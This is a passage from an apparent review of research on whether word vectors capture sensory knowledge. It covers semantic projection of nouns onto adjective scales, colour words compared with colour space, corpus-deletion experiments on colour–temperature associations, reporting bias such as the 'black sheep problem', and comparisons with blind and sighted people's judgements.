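Dividing by the length of $a$ changes the units but not the order of the nouns.

Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, the first reflecting how much a word has to do with sound and the second how loud that sound is. (The numbers in real vectors have no such labels.) Let *loud* be (4, 1), *noisy* (3, 2), *quiet* (4, −1) and *silent* (3, 0). *Loud* and *quiet* then have a cosine similarity of 15/17, or 0.88. The four differences between a loud word and a quiet word are (0, 2), (1, 1), (−1, 3) and (0, 2), and their average is (0, 2). Three invented nouns come out as follows:

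| | Vector | Cosine with *loud* | Inner product with *loud* | Score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| thunder | (2, 2) | 0.86 | 10 | 2 |
| conversation | (5, 0.5) | 0.99 | 20.5 | 0.5 |
| whisper | (6, −1) | 0.92 | 23 | −1 |

Thunder comes last on both measures when the nouns are judged by *loud* alone, because the other two have more to do with sound in general. Subtracting the quiet words cancels the first number, which both ends share, and gives the correct order. Real vectors need the subtraction for a similar reason. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026), which uses such lines to score the shapes of objects, notes that almost all word vectors share a large component, and that subtracting the antonym removes it.

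### Fifty-two tests

*Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) is the main test of the method. It used GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion words of web pages and covered nine categories, including animals, clothing, sports, weather and US states. Most categories had 50 members, and each category was paired with some of 17 features, such as size, danger and gender. Three words marked each end of a scale, so each line was the average of the nine differences between word vectors from opposite ends.

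For every pairing of a category with a feature, 25 people placed each item on a sliding scale from 0 to 100. The ends of the scale were labeled with the same words that defined the line, such as "small, little or tiny" and "large, big or huge". The researchers began with 56 pairings and dropped four on which people hardly agreed, including cities by temperature and clothing by size.

Across the other 52 pairings, the median correlation between the projections and people's average ratings was 0.47. It rose to 0.52 after an adjustment for the limited reliability of the ratings, so a typical line accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation that it could have explained. The lines also put a median of 65 per cent of pairs of items in the same order as people did, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In 32 of the 52 pairings, both measures were significantly better than chance. Gender gave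 the best results, with correlations from 0.70 for animals to 0.94 for first names, but leaving it out lowers the median correlation only to about 0.44.

*What words can convey*, the McGovern Institute's account of the study at MIT, reports that the vectors organised words "very much like the human volunteers". This fairly describes the best lines, but the method failed at least one of the two tests in 20 pairings.

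When the researchers projected nouns onto the words for only one end of the scale, the median correlation fell to 0.06. Grand, Blank and colleagues' *Semantic projection* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives separate figures of 0.18 for the high end, such as *large*, and 0 for the low end.

The lines also order less extreme items, though not as well. Grand and colleagues tested this because a few extreme items might have produced the good results, since *whale* probably appears near *big* and *mouse* near *small*. They took the 32 successful pairings and removed the ten items that people had rated most extreme. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, and the share of pairs in the right order fell from 73 to 66 per cent. People also agreed slightly less about the remaining items, with the reliability of their ratings falling from 0.95 to 0.90. The researchers found no significant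 difference between the two declines.

### Scales for the senses

Twelve of the 52 pairings concern features that people can see, hear or feel:

| Things | Feature | Correlation | 95% interval | Pairs in the right order | Significant on both measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Wetness | 0.79 | 0.66 to 0.89 | 76% | yes |
| Mythological creatures | Size | 0.70 | 0.54 to 0.82 | 76% | yes |
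| Animals | Size | 0.67 | 0.51 to 0.80 | 74% | yes |
| US states | Temperature | 0.57 | 0.32 to 0.79 | 74% | yes |
| Weather | Wetness | 0.51 | 0.22 to 0.73 | 68% | yes |
| Weather | Temperature | 0.47 | 0.18 to 0.68 | 66% | yes |
| Animals | Speed | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.58 | 62% | no |
| US states | Size | 0.35 | 0.05 to 0.57 | 58% | no |
| Cities | Size | 0.14 | −0.10 to 0.37 | 56% | no |
| Animals | Weight | 0.07 | −0.32 to 0.42 | 51% | no |
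| Sports | Speed | 0.03 | −0.29 to 0.35 | 52% | no |
| Animals | Loudness | −0.08 | −0.43 to 0.28 | 48% | no |

Half of them pass both tests, compared with 26 of the other 40. These results are better evidence about properties than most probe scores because the lines are not fitted to human ratings and so cannot overfit them. Every comparison also stays inside one category, so separating animals from tools does not raise a line's score. Separating smaller groups within a category, such as fish or insects, can still raise it.

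The wetness scale probably sorts animals partly by where they live. The words for its wet end were *wet*, *water* and *ocean*, and those for its dry end were *dry*, *country* and *land*. The 34 animals included *whale*, *orca*, *dolphin*, *salmon*, *swordfish* and *goldfish*. A line from *land* to *ocean* would separate these from *camel* and *horse* by habitat, which encyclopedias state outright. The raters saw the same six words, so they may have judged habitat too. The correlation of 0.79 is the highest in the table, but it is weak evidence of how well the vectors encode how wet anything feels. Temperature has a milder version of the problem, because the words for its hot end included *tropical*, which describes a climate and so suits Hawaii, but also goes with certain storms.

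The gap between size and weight is harder to explain, because the same 34 animals gave 0.67 for size and 0.07 for weight. Large animals are nearly always heavy, so the size line would probably have ordered them well by weight too. The problem seems to be the words that defined the weight line, which were *heavy*, *fat* and *thick* against *light*, *skinny* and *thin*. *Fat* and *skinny* describe an animal's build, not its weight, since a fat hamster is still lighter than a skinny horse. *Heavy* and *light* also appear with words like traffic, rain, music and lamps, while *large* and *small* have fewer unrelated associations.

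Other results also suggest that the choice of words matters. For clothing, the correlation was 0.37 for wealth but −0.09 for cost, a closely related idea. Even lines for the same feature often pointed in different directions. The average cosine between one of the nine differences and the mean of the other eight was 0.53, an angle of about 58 degrees. A projection, like a probe, can therefore fail even when the vectors contain the information.

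The same caution applies to loudness. The words for its quiet end were *soft*, *silent* and *quiet*, and *soft* also describes touch. Grand and colleagues tested loudness only on animals, and the interval was wide enough to include a modest positive correlation. Their list of weather phenomena includes both *thunder* and *rain*, but they projected it only onto lines for danger, temperature and wetness, so they did not test whether thunder comes out louder than rain.

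The animal result still seems at odds with the work of Chersoni and colleagues, whose probes predicted Binder's ratings for Loud very well. Both findings would make sense if the vectors distinguished loud kinds of thing from quiet kinds, but not louder members of the same kind from quieter ones. A single test on 34 animals can't establish that.

### Why some scales fail

Grand and colleagues suggest that the senses differ in how consistently people name what they perceive. If speakers use many different words for the same quality, each word appears in fewer contexts, so its vector is noisier and it has less influence on the vectors of other words. Speakers might also name a quality consistently but seldom mention it in writing, which would have a similar effect. Grand and colleagues offer this as something to test and note that researchers could measure how consistently people name things.

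The idea might explain why loudness failed, but it doesn't explain the whole table. Size and weight both have common, agreed names in English, and speed worked no better for sports (0.03) than weight did for animals.

A line between two opposite adjectives may also measure something other than the feature it is named for. In the 1950s, psychologists asked people to rate words on many scales, such as *soft* to *hard*, and found that three dimensions accounted for most of the variation: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found much the same pattern in the fixed word vectors that form the first layer of a language model. They projected 301 words onto 28 lines between opposites, and the projections correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7. Three dimensions accounted for 40 to 55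 per cent of the variation in the projections.

People tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big, so a word's position between *soft* and *hard* may partly reflect whether people think well of it. When Kozlowski and colleagues applied a transformation that removes such overlap between directions, the average correlation with human ratings dropped by about a fifth. The overlap is therefore part of how people judge words, and a good correlation on a touch scale may come from associations other than touch.

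### Other vectors

GloVe gave the best results of the five models that Grand and colleagues tried. Word2Vec's median correlation was only 0.33:

| Model | Median correlation | 95% interval | Median share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.55 | 65% |
| BERT | 0.42 | 0.35 to 0.47 | 65% |
| fastText | 0.41 | 0.29 to 0.50 | 64% |
| Word2Vec | 0.33 | 0.27 to 0.40 | 62% |
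| ELMo | 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.36 | 59% |

BERT and the earlier ELMo take context into account, but that did not help here. The models also differ in training text, so the ranking is weak evidence of which algorithm is better.

Social scientists still use static vectors for this kind of measurement. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, argues that they suit it because anyone can build a direction from a few words and inspect which words lie near it, whereas vectors from newer models mix meaning with grammar and punctuation. The main weakness, Plisiecki notes, is that static vectors blend a word's senses. *Mammoth*, for example, is both an animal and an adjective for anything enormous, and the size line greatly overestimates how big the animal is.

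### Fitting the line to human ratings

That example is from Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, who tried to repair bad lines with some of the ratings that Grand and colleagues had collected. They looked for a direction $f$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$J_f=\sum_i\left(w_i\cdot f-c\,y_i-b\right)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the vector of word $i$, $y_i$ is its average human rating, and $c$ and $b$ are constants that convert ratings into positions on the line. A line fitted this way to at most 50 words overfits. Erk and Apidianaki got a perfect fit even after shuffling the ratings among the words, and lines fitted to ratings alone did little better than chance on new words.

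The method worked once they brought back the adjectives, adding the words for the two ends as extra training words with extreme ratings and penalising any direction that strayed far from the original antonym line. They measured the share of pairs in the right order, counting pairs of two new words and pairs of one new word and one training word. With GloVe, this share rose from 64 per cent for antonym lines to 80 per cent for the fitted ones. The worst fifth of the antonym lines gained 27 points on average, and the best fifth gained 2. The share rose from 46 to 78 per cent for sports ordered by speed, and from 69 to 76 per cent for weather ordered by temperature. Small animals remained a problem, and both kinds of line put *ant* far from its proper place.

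The measure flatters the fitted lines, however. Once the training words are in the right order, a program that put every new word exactly in the middle of them would get about 75 per cent of the mixed pairs right without any information about the new words. Neu, Dillon and Erk (2025), in *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity*, report pairs of new words separately. They also introduce a simpler way of fitting, which needs no adjectives. For words $a$ and $b$, where people rated $b$ higher, the penalty is

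$$\max\left(0,\;d-s_b+s_a\right)$$

where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are their positions on the line. The penalty is zero once $b$ is ahead by at least the margin $d$, so training concerns only the order of the words and not their exact ratings. On the data of Grand and colleagues, with a smaller set of GloVe vectors, the results were:

| Line | Pairs of new words in the right order | Including pairs with training words |
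|---|---|---|
| Antonyms only | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Erk and Apidianaki's fitted line | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Neu and colleagues' ranking method | 70.3% | 79.7% |

The first column is the fairer comparison, and it shows a gain of about seven points. The vectors therefore contain more information about these scales than opposite adjectives bring out, but the 80 per cent figure overstates the difference. A fitted line is also a kind of probe, since it is fitted to human answers, so it lacks the main advantage of the original method, which needs only six well-chosen words.

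### From white to black

Brightness is a cleaner test of ordering by sight than size is, because people can't judge it by touch. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* (Carter, Keller and Hoffman, 2025) used 45 nouns that people in an earlier study had placed on a slider from white to black, ranging from things like snow to things like charcoal. Carter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict these ratings from word vectors, using nine tenths of the nouns for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this until every noun had been tested. The squared correlation between predictions and ratings was only 0.09 with Word2Vec vectors, but about 0.6 with vectors from the larger version of BERT.

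A low score with Word2Vec vectors would prove little on its own, because the network has 300 inputs and only around 40 training words. But the network learned from BERT's vectors, which are even longer, with the same few examples. BERT trained only on text, so the difference suggests that text contains more information about how dark things are than the network could get from Word2Vec.

A second test used 274 concrete nouns from Binder's set, most of them neither especially bright nor especially dark, and Word2Vec's squared correlation was 0.02. For the same kind of nouns, it reached 0.60 on Binder's ratings for Shape. Those ratings measure how much shape matters to a thing, not what shape it has, so the 0.60 reflects links between words and senses and is not evidence about ordering.

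## Colour words, and experiments that remove text from the corpus

Researchers have studied colour words more closely than any other sensory words. Colour scientists had already measured how similar colours look to people, which gives researchers independent data to compare with word vectors. People born blind can learn about colour only through language, so their answers show what language can convey without sight.

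### Colour words and the colours they name

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used a map of colours called CIELAB. It gives every colour three coordinates: lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours on the map corresponds to how different they look. The researchers placed words on the map using data from a study in which 51 Americans named each of 330 colour samples. The position of *maroon*, for instance, is the average position of the samples that people called maroon. Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 words that people used at least 100 times.

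They then ranked pairs of colour words by how close the colours are on the map, ranked them again by how similar the word vectors are, and compared the rankings using *Kendall's τ*. This measure is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The vectors that involve no language model gave these results:

| Vectors, all from web pages | Kendall's τ | Significantly above zero |
|---|---|---|
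| PMI table, window of one word | 0.14 | no |
| PMI table, window of two words | 0.11 | no |
| PMI table, window of three words | 0.17 | yes |
| fastText | 0.23 | yes |

A τ of 0.23 means that the two rankings put about 62 per cent of comparisons in the same order, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The relations among colour words therefore loosely resemble those among the colours themselves. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours among the words, the correlations were no longer significant.

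They conclude that language models such as BERT encode the colour map markedly better than simple counts. The advantage is clear over the PMI tables but less clear over fastText. Each of BERT's many layers has its own vector for a word, and with ordinary sentences as input the layers averaged 0.20. BERT's best layer reached 0.26 and the best layer of any model 0.33, but picking the best of many layers after seeing the scores favours the language models.

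A second test in the same paper gave scores that look much better. Abdou and colleagues represented each colour sample by the average vector of the words people had used for it, and trained a linear probe to predict the sample's position on the map. After subtracting what the probe could explain with the colours shuffled, it still explained over 70 per cent of the variation for nearly every kind of vector. But the test held out only colour samples, so the same words appeared in training and testing. With only 18 words and hundreds of numbers per word, a probe can learn a separate position for each word, whatever the vectors contain, and then place a new sample by its names. Random vectors would probably have done about as well. This may be why the PMI tables (0.70 to 0.72), fastText (0.72) and BERT (up to 0.76) scored so similarly.

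The looser match in the first test seems to come from broad groups of colours. Both on the map and in BERT's vectors, the neighbours of *violet* include *purple*, *lavender*, *pink* and *orange*, and the words furthest from it include *olive*, *black* and *gray*. Abdou and colleagues found no consistent agreement about the order of colours within such groups. Hues form a loop, but these results don't show that the vectors place them around it in the right order. *Color Me Correctly* (2025) reports much the same pattern in the newer text vectors that guide image generators. Colour words clustered by hue, but their distances correlated only weakly with those in any of the colour spaces it tried.

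Some colour words matched the map better than others, and the ranking was similar for fastText and the language models. Warm colours such as yellow, orange and red matched better on average than blue and green. Abdou and colleagues connect this with a finding by Gibson and colleagues (2017) that people communicate more efficiently about warm colours, perhaps because warm colours more often belong to objects and cool colours to backgrounds.

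Words that describe a wider range of nouns also matched the map better, while words that occur largely in fixed phrases, as *red* does in *Red Army* and *black* in *Black Death*, matched it less well. Words that appeared more often in plain statements of colour, such as "the banana is yellow", did not match it any better. These patterns are suggestive at most, because they rest on only 18 words.

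### Why blue is cold

People also associate colours with other qualities, such as red with heat and anger, and blue with cold and calm. Armin Saysani and colleagues asked 20 sighted people and 12 people blind from birth to rate nine colour words on 17 seven-point scales, such as cold to hot, soft to hard and selfless to jealous. The blind people agreed with one another less than the sighted people did, but the two groups' answers were broadly similar.

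Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, tested whether word vectors contain the same links. They used semantic projection, drawing a line between two adjectives and measuring the cosine between each colour word and that line. All the vectors were fastText vectors, some trained on web pages and Wikipedia, some on film and television subtitles, and some on five equal sections of the Corpus of Contemporary American English (fiction, news, magazines, academic writing and speech).

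Fiction predicted people's ratings best. When a colour moved one standard deviation along the line, sighted people's ratings moved by 0.68 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.59 to 0.77) and blind people's by 0.46 (0.34 to 0.57). Speech, mostly news programmes and talk radio in this corpus, did worst. The subtitles were one and a half times the size of the fiction and the web text about ten times, yet both did worse, so the kind of text mattered more than the amount.

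A few strongly associated pairs might have produced the whole result. For example, 18 per cent of people answer "green" when they hear "unripe". Van Paridon and colleagues therefore added a second predictor, how often people give each colour as a response to each adjective. The effects of the projections fell only to 0.58 for sighted people and 0.37 for blind people.

The effects look smaller with more raters. Van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, added 130 sighted American students and found effects of 0.40 for sighted people and 0.33 for blind people. Students in the two follow-up studies answered online, and in the larger one they agreed with one another less than the original raters had. But the figure for the same twelve blind people also fell, so part of the drop must come from changes in the analysis. Both figures are for individuals'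 ratings, which vary a great deal, so they are not comparable with the correlations Grand and colleagues report for average ratings.

The links are also only indirectly related to what colours look like. Only three of the 17 scales (cold to hot, soft to hard, and light to heavy) describe touch, and most of the others concern emotion or value. A vector that reflected only whether people write about black in gloomy contexts could get several of them right.

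*Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025), the fuller account, again found that fiction gave the most predictive vectors, which predicted people's associations better than GPT-4 did. However, *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, by Kushin Mukherjee and colleagues, found that GPT-4's ratings of how strongly concepts go with particular colours correlated strongly with people's.

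### Taking the sentences out

The vectors could have learned "blue is cold" from phrases like "blue with cold", or less directly. The 2021 study and van Paridon and Lupyan's later one tested this by deleting sentences from the fiction corpus, training new vectors on the rest, and checking how well they still predicted people's ratings.

An invented example shows how colour words could be linked to temperature indirectly. Suppose only two neighbouring words matter, *snow* and *flame*, and the PMI values with them are (2, 0) for *cold*, (0, 2) for *hot*, (1.5, 0) for *white* and (0, 1.5) for *red*. The line from *cold* to *hot* is then (−2, 2). *Red* has a cosine of 0.71 with this line and *white* has −0.71, although no colour word appears beside *hot* or *cold*. Deleting every sentence that contains both *white* and *cold* would therefore change nothing, but deleting every sentence with *snow*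 or *flame* would leave *red* and *white* with no position on the line.

The experiments removed three kinds of sentence:

| Sentences deleted | Share of the corpus | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Those with both a colour word and a word from one of the scales | 1% | no meaningful change |
| Those with any of the ten nearest neighbours of the words being tested | 80% | weaker |
| Those with a word that people themselves use to link a colour and an adjective | 31% | weakest |

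The researchers collected the linking words for the last row by asking 100 students questions such as "What is something that is red and fast?" They used every answer that at least two students gave for the same combination, a total of 242 words.

Deleting the first kind of sentence removed the direct evidence, or first-order co-occurrence, but the associations survived. Karkada and colleagues found the same for months when they neutralised the counts between month names. The result also counts against Van Paridon and colleagues' suggestion that fiction did well because novels are full of idioms such as "turning blue with cold". The first deletion removed idioms of this form, though it would have missed "red with anger" because the scale used the word *angry*.

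The researchers could not delete all second-order co-occurrence, because words like *the* appear near everything and removing them would have deleted nearly the whole corpus. The next best test was to delete sentences containing the linking words, and this did the most damage. Loss of text cannot be the whole reason, because deleting 80 per cent of the corpus did less harm than deleting 31 per cent. But the 242 linking words appear in so much of the corpus that some must be very common, and deleting so many sentences about everyday things may have made the vectors worse at representing colours in general. Neither paper reports a fairer comparison that also deletes sentences containing 242 equally common words unrelated to colour.

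Van Paridon and Lupyan then modified Word2Vec to record each colour's position on each line, such as the one from *hot* to *cold*, after every training sentence. They ranked the sentences by how far each moved the colour towards its final position. In the 1,000 sentences that contributed most to the position of *blue* between *hot* and *cold*, *cold* appeared 447 times, *hot* 326 times and *blue* 303 times. One of the most influential sentences described cold seaside air and its smell of fish and pine, and didn't mention any colour.

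As expected, all 1,000 sentences contained at least one of the three words, and very few contained more than one. In Word2Vec, a sentence changes only the vectors of words that are in it, and sentences with both a colour and a temperature are rare. The more informative result is that the top 1 per cent of sentences contained 2 to 6 per cent of all uses of the students' linking words, two to six times the share an even spread would give.

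The experiments are good evidence that the vectors get these associations mostly from second-order co-occurrence, through words such as *snow*, *banana* and *ice*. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan reach the same conclusion in the 2025 paper. It is less clear whether people's associations work this way. In the 2021 study, ratings varied slightly more for combinations where students agreed on a linking word. If people got from *yellow* to *ripe* by thinking of a banana, those ratings should have varied less.

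### Black sheep and green bananas

Static vectors are much worse at capturing how things look, such as tomatoes being red, than at capturing loose associations, such as red being hot. In the tests by Sommerauer and Fokkens, classifiers for red and yellow things improved less on a baseline of always answering "yes" than classifiers for dangerous things did.

*Distributional Semantics in Technicolor* (Bruni, Boleda and colleagues, 2012) used a test that needed no training. It took 52 nouns with one obvious colour, such as *crow* and *parsley*, and ranked eleven colour words by their cosine with each noun. The vectors were weighted co-occurrence counts from 2.7 billion words of web pages and Wikipedia. The right colour typically ranked third with a window of 20 words on each side, and fifth with a window of two. It ranked first for 11 nouns with the wide window and 13 with the narrow one. Guessing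 would put it first for about five. Vectors made from the colours in photographs put the right colour first for 24 to 27 nouns.

*Grounding word representations in the visual world*, a set of lecture slides by Baroni (2015), lists some odd mistakes from this work, including green coffee, blue violins, white crows and black flour. The last two swap the opposites *black* and *white*, which is easy to do when the words have such similar neighbours.

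Part of the problem is the method. The cosine between *coffee* and *brown* measures whether the two words have the same neighbours, and an adjective and a noun often don't, even when people regularly use them together. Bruni and colleagues got promising early results by counting how often each colour word appeared directly with each noun, but dropped the idea because it gives no information about pairs that never occur together. Direct, or first-order, co-occurrence may therefore be better evidence for the usual colours of things, though it made no measurable difference for the coldness of blue.

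Direct counts are also unreliable, because people seldom mention what everyone knows. The blog post *language bias and black sheep* (2016) describes the "black sheep problem", which it credits to Meg Mitchell. Anyone estimating the colour of sheep from text would conclude that nearly all of them are black. Most sheep are white, but few writers say so, and English has an idiom about black ones. The post adds that Benjamin Van Durme had discussed the same example in a 2010 dissertation, under the name *reporting bias*.

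Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, measured the bias for colour. They asked people how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven colours, and compared the answers with phrases in Google's collection of digitised books. *Green banana* turned out to be more than four times as common as *yellow banana*. They also divided the objects by how many usual colours they have:

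| Objects | Number | Share of mentions with a colour word in front | Most frequent colour in books matches people's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One usual colour, such as carrots | 198 | 5.6% | 44% |
| Two to four, such as apples | 208 | 9.7% | 30% |
| Any colour, such as shirts | 115 | 20.3% | 34% |

The third column clearly shows reporting bias: writers name the colour of a shirt nearly four times as often as that of a carrot. There is weaker evidence for Paik and colleagues' expectation that the counts would be least accurate for objects with one colour. The colour most often named with an object was right more often for these objects than for the others. On the other measures, the groups differed little compared with the variation within each group.

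Word2Vec and GloVe do not use raw counts, and PMI would correct some of the error by accounting for how common each colour word is. Rabinovich and Carmeli (2022), in *Exploration of the Usage of Color Terms by Color-blind Participants*, counted colour words on the discussion site Reddit, where ordinary writers used *green* about 2.7 times as often as *yellow*. If books are similar, this correction would reduce the ratio of green to yellow bananas from about 4.3 to 1.6, so green bananas would still be mentioned more often. The correction also would not remove the effect of an idiom.

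Paik and colleagues tested three language models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, but no static vectors. When completing sentences such as "Most bananas are", the models were about as accurate as the counts from books, or less accurate. Their answers also agreed more closely with the books than with people, so the bias in text also affected models that can do much more than count neighbouring words.

Larger models later overcame much of this reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested models of different sizes on the same 521 objects. Counts of the colour adjectives directly before each noun gave the right answer for 36 per cent of objects, while the largest version of Google's PaLM, after seeing five examples, was right for 65 per cent. On objects with one usual colour it reached 81 per cent, and the largest GPT-3 reached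 82. As PaLM grew, its answers moved closer to people's judgements and slightly away from the counts. Text therefore contains far more information about the colours of things than these adjectives provide. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues suggest that large models may use longer passages, or distinguish phrases with *most*, which name the usual colour, from other phrases, which name unusual ones. A static vector cannot make this second distinction, because it records which words were nearby and not what the sentence said about them.

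Colour words also have nonliteral uses, as in *white wine* and *green future*. Bruni and colleagues compared 227 literal and 115 nonliteral phrases, and found that their window-based vectors for the colour and the noun were more similar in the literal ones. The difference was clear for *black* and *green*, whose nonliteral uses are associated with particular topics (race and ecology, respectively). For *blue* and *red*, in phrases like *blue shark* and *red meat*, the text vectors showed no difference, but vectors from photographs did.

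### Colour-blind writers

If word statistics reflect what writers see, they should differ slightly for people who see colours differently. Rabinovich and Carmeli tested this on 2,523 Reddit users who said they had red-green colour blindness. They compared 10 million of these users' sentences with 46 million from other users, matched for topic and for the proportion of men and women. They removed any sentence that might be about colour blindness, along with 140 fixed phrases and names such as *Green Bay*.

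Colour-blind writers used *red* and *green* about as often as other writers did, but applied them a little less to nouns that bring a clear picture to mind. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how clearly a noun does this, nouns after *red* averaged 0.744 for colour-blind writers and 0.768 for the others, and nouns after *green* averaged 0.716 and 0.733. With *brown*, colour-blind writers had the higher average. Rabinovich and Carmeli estimated most of these scores from static vectors, which makes this one of the few studies to use word vectors to measure writers' perception. On 500 test words, the estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.76 using fastText, 0.75 using Word2Vec and 0.68 using GloVe.

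*Red* and *green* were also harder for BERT to predict in sentences by colour-blind writers. When the researchers hid *red* in a sentence and had BERT rank all possible words for the gap, *red* came 109th on average for colour-blind writers and 95th for the others. For *green*, the average ranks were 164th and 139th.

These differences are very small, between 0.07 and 0.12 standard deviations. The true differences may be larger, because about 8 per cent of men are colour-blind and the comparison group, nearly all men, probably included about a thousand colour-blind people who had not said so. But the significance tests treated every sentence as independent, although many came from the same people, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. When Rabinovich and Carmeli split the comparison group into two random halves as a check, the nouns after *royal* differed by 0.09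 standard deviations, more than the nouns after *green* did between colour-blind writers and everyone else. The result for *red* is more reliable. Even so, people who cannot easily tell red from green write about red almost exactly as others do, presumably because they learned the word from the same sentences.

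## Word vectors compared with blind and sighted people

People born blind can show what language teaches about colours and about how animals and objects look, since few of them have touched, for example, a giraffe. The language around them is much like everyone else's. Campbell, Righter and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing language input in homes of blind and sighted children*, made daylong recordings of 15 blind and 15 sighted children averaging 16 months old. Both groups heard largely similar speech, including highly visual words. *Comparing utterance types and contents in the input*, also based on home recordings of 15 blind and 15 sighted infants, found that blind children heard slightly more statements, but otherwise very similar kinds of utterance and content.

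If blind people know something about appearance that word vectors do not encode, either language contains information that the vectors do not capture or blind people have another source, such as touch.

### Sorting animals by appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn the sentence "marigolds are yellow" and still believe that yellow was a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, considered two explanations of how blind people learn about appearance. Blind people may remember what sighted people say, such as "elephants are grey". Or they may infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, concluding that robins have feathers because robins are birds.

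The study compared 20 adults born blind with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Another 35 sighted people did some of the tasks online, and their answers served as a standard. In the main task, the blind and sighted adults sorted 30 cards with animal names, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put both in the same pile. They correlated these shares between the groups, and also with the evolutionary distance between the animals, a measure of taxonomy.

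To find out which features are easy to describe, they asked people to label their piles and calculated how often sighted people used the same words:

$$D=\frac{\sum_{i} n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of times people used word $i$ for a given animal's pile, and $N$ is the total number of words they used for that pile. $D$ is the chance that two words drawn at random from these labels are the same.

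| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between blind and sighted people's sorting | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Correlation with evolutionary distance, sighted people | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with evolutionary distance, blind people | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Sighted people's agreement on wording ($D$) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to describe, but it was the feature on which blind and sighted people agreed least. Sighted people reliably grouped white animals together (polar bear, sheep and swan) and pink ones together (pig and flamingo), but blind people did not. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people learn about appearance mainly by inference, since people who relied on descriptions should do best on the feature that is easiest to describe. Colour is harder to infer than shape or texture because it depends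 much less on what kind of animal something is.

The mistakes that blind people made fit this explanation better than the correlations do. When asked whether each of another 30 animals had scales, feathers, skin or fur, 90 per cent of blind participants correctly said that pigeons have feathers. But half said that hippos have fur, 45 per cent said that rhinos do and 30 per cent said that elephants do, as one would expect of people who know that these are mammals and that most mammals are furry. Just over half said that sharks have scales, while three quarters of sighted people said skin. The blind participants were closer to the truth, since sharks have scales that are too small to see easily.

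The researchers also asked which of three animals differed most in shape from the other two. Given a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65 per cent of sighted people chose the parrot, because ostriches and giraffes both have long necks and legs. Among blind people, 63 per cent chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

Size and height showed a similar contrast between broad categories and details. On average, blind and sighted people ranked 13 animals by size and 15 by height in nearly the same order. Individually, though, blind people put only 50 per cent of the animals in the standard position for size and 30 per cent for height, compared with 81 and 62 per cent for sighted people. Both groups put elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only sighted people consistently put bears above cows.

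Taxonomy seems to explain only part of the agreement between blind and sighted people. If evolutionary distance were the only thing their sorting had in common, the correlation between the groups would be roughly the product of their correlations with it, which is 0.23 (0.45 × 0.50) for shape and less than 0.01 for colour. The observed correlations were 0.81 and 0.35. For shape, inference from everyday kinds and habitats could account for much of the rest, since everyday categories differ from evolutionary ones. People group dolphins with sharks, for example. Touch may also contribute. The agreement on colour is harder to explain this way, because sighted people's colour piles were unrelated to taxonomy. Blind people most likely learned some of those colours from descriptions.

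### The model without inference

Neither of Kim and colleagues' explanations involves word statistics. *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, a letter by Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan responding to the study, argued that Kim and colleagues had rejected language as a source of such knowledge too early. Lewis and colleagues used static vectors like those of Word2Vec and fastText, whose training involves no explicit reasoning. They compared the animals' vectors with those of appearance words, such as *skin* and *feathers*, and used the cosines to estimate how similar the animals are in shape, texture and colour.

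These estimates correlated significantly with people's sorting by shape, texture and colour. They matched colour sorting much less well than shape sorting, and predicted it only for blind people. The vectors also predicted whether an animal has scales, skin, fur or feathers well above chance. Similarities between the animals' vectors also correlated with evolutionary distance. The inference explanation leaves open how blind people learn that an ostrich is a bird in the first place, and Lewis and colleagues took this correlation as an answer, since word patterns contain that information too.

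The correlations that Lewis and colleagues plot for the sorting tasks are modest, all below 0.5. By comparison, blind people's sorting by shape correlated with sighted people's at 0.81.

Their letter also covered a second study of blind people's knowledge. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues asked 25 people born blind and 22 sighted people to rate the similarity of pairs of verbs from 1 to 7. The verbs included 15 for looking, such as *peek* and *stare*, and 15 for giving off light, such as *sparkle* and *glow*. Each person rated about 2,000 pairs, which took six to eight hours over several weeks. Another 266 sighted people rated smaller sets online, and their combined ratings served as a reference.

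| Verbs | Correlation of sighted group with reference | Correlation of blind group with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Giving off light | 0.91 | 0.93 |

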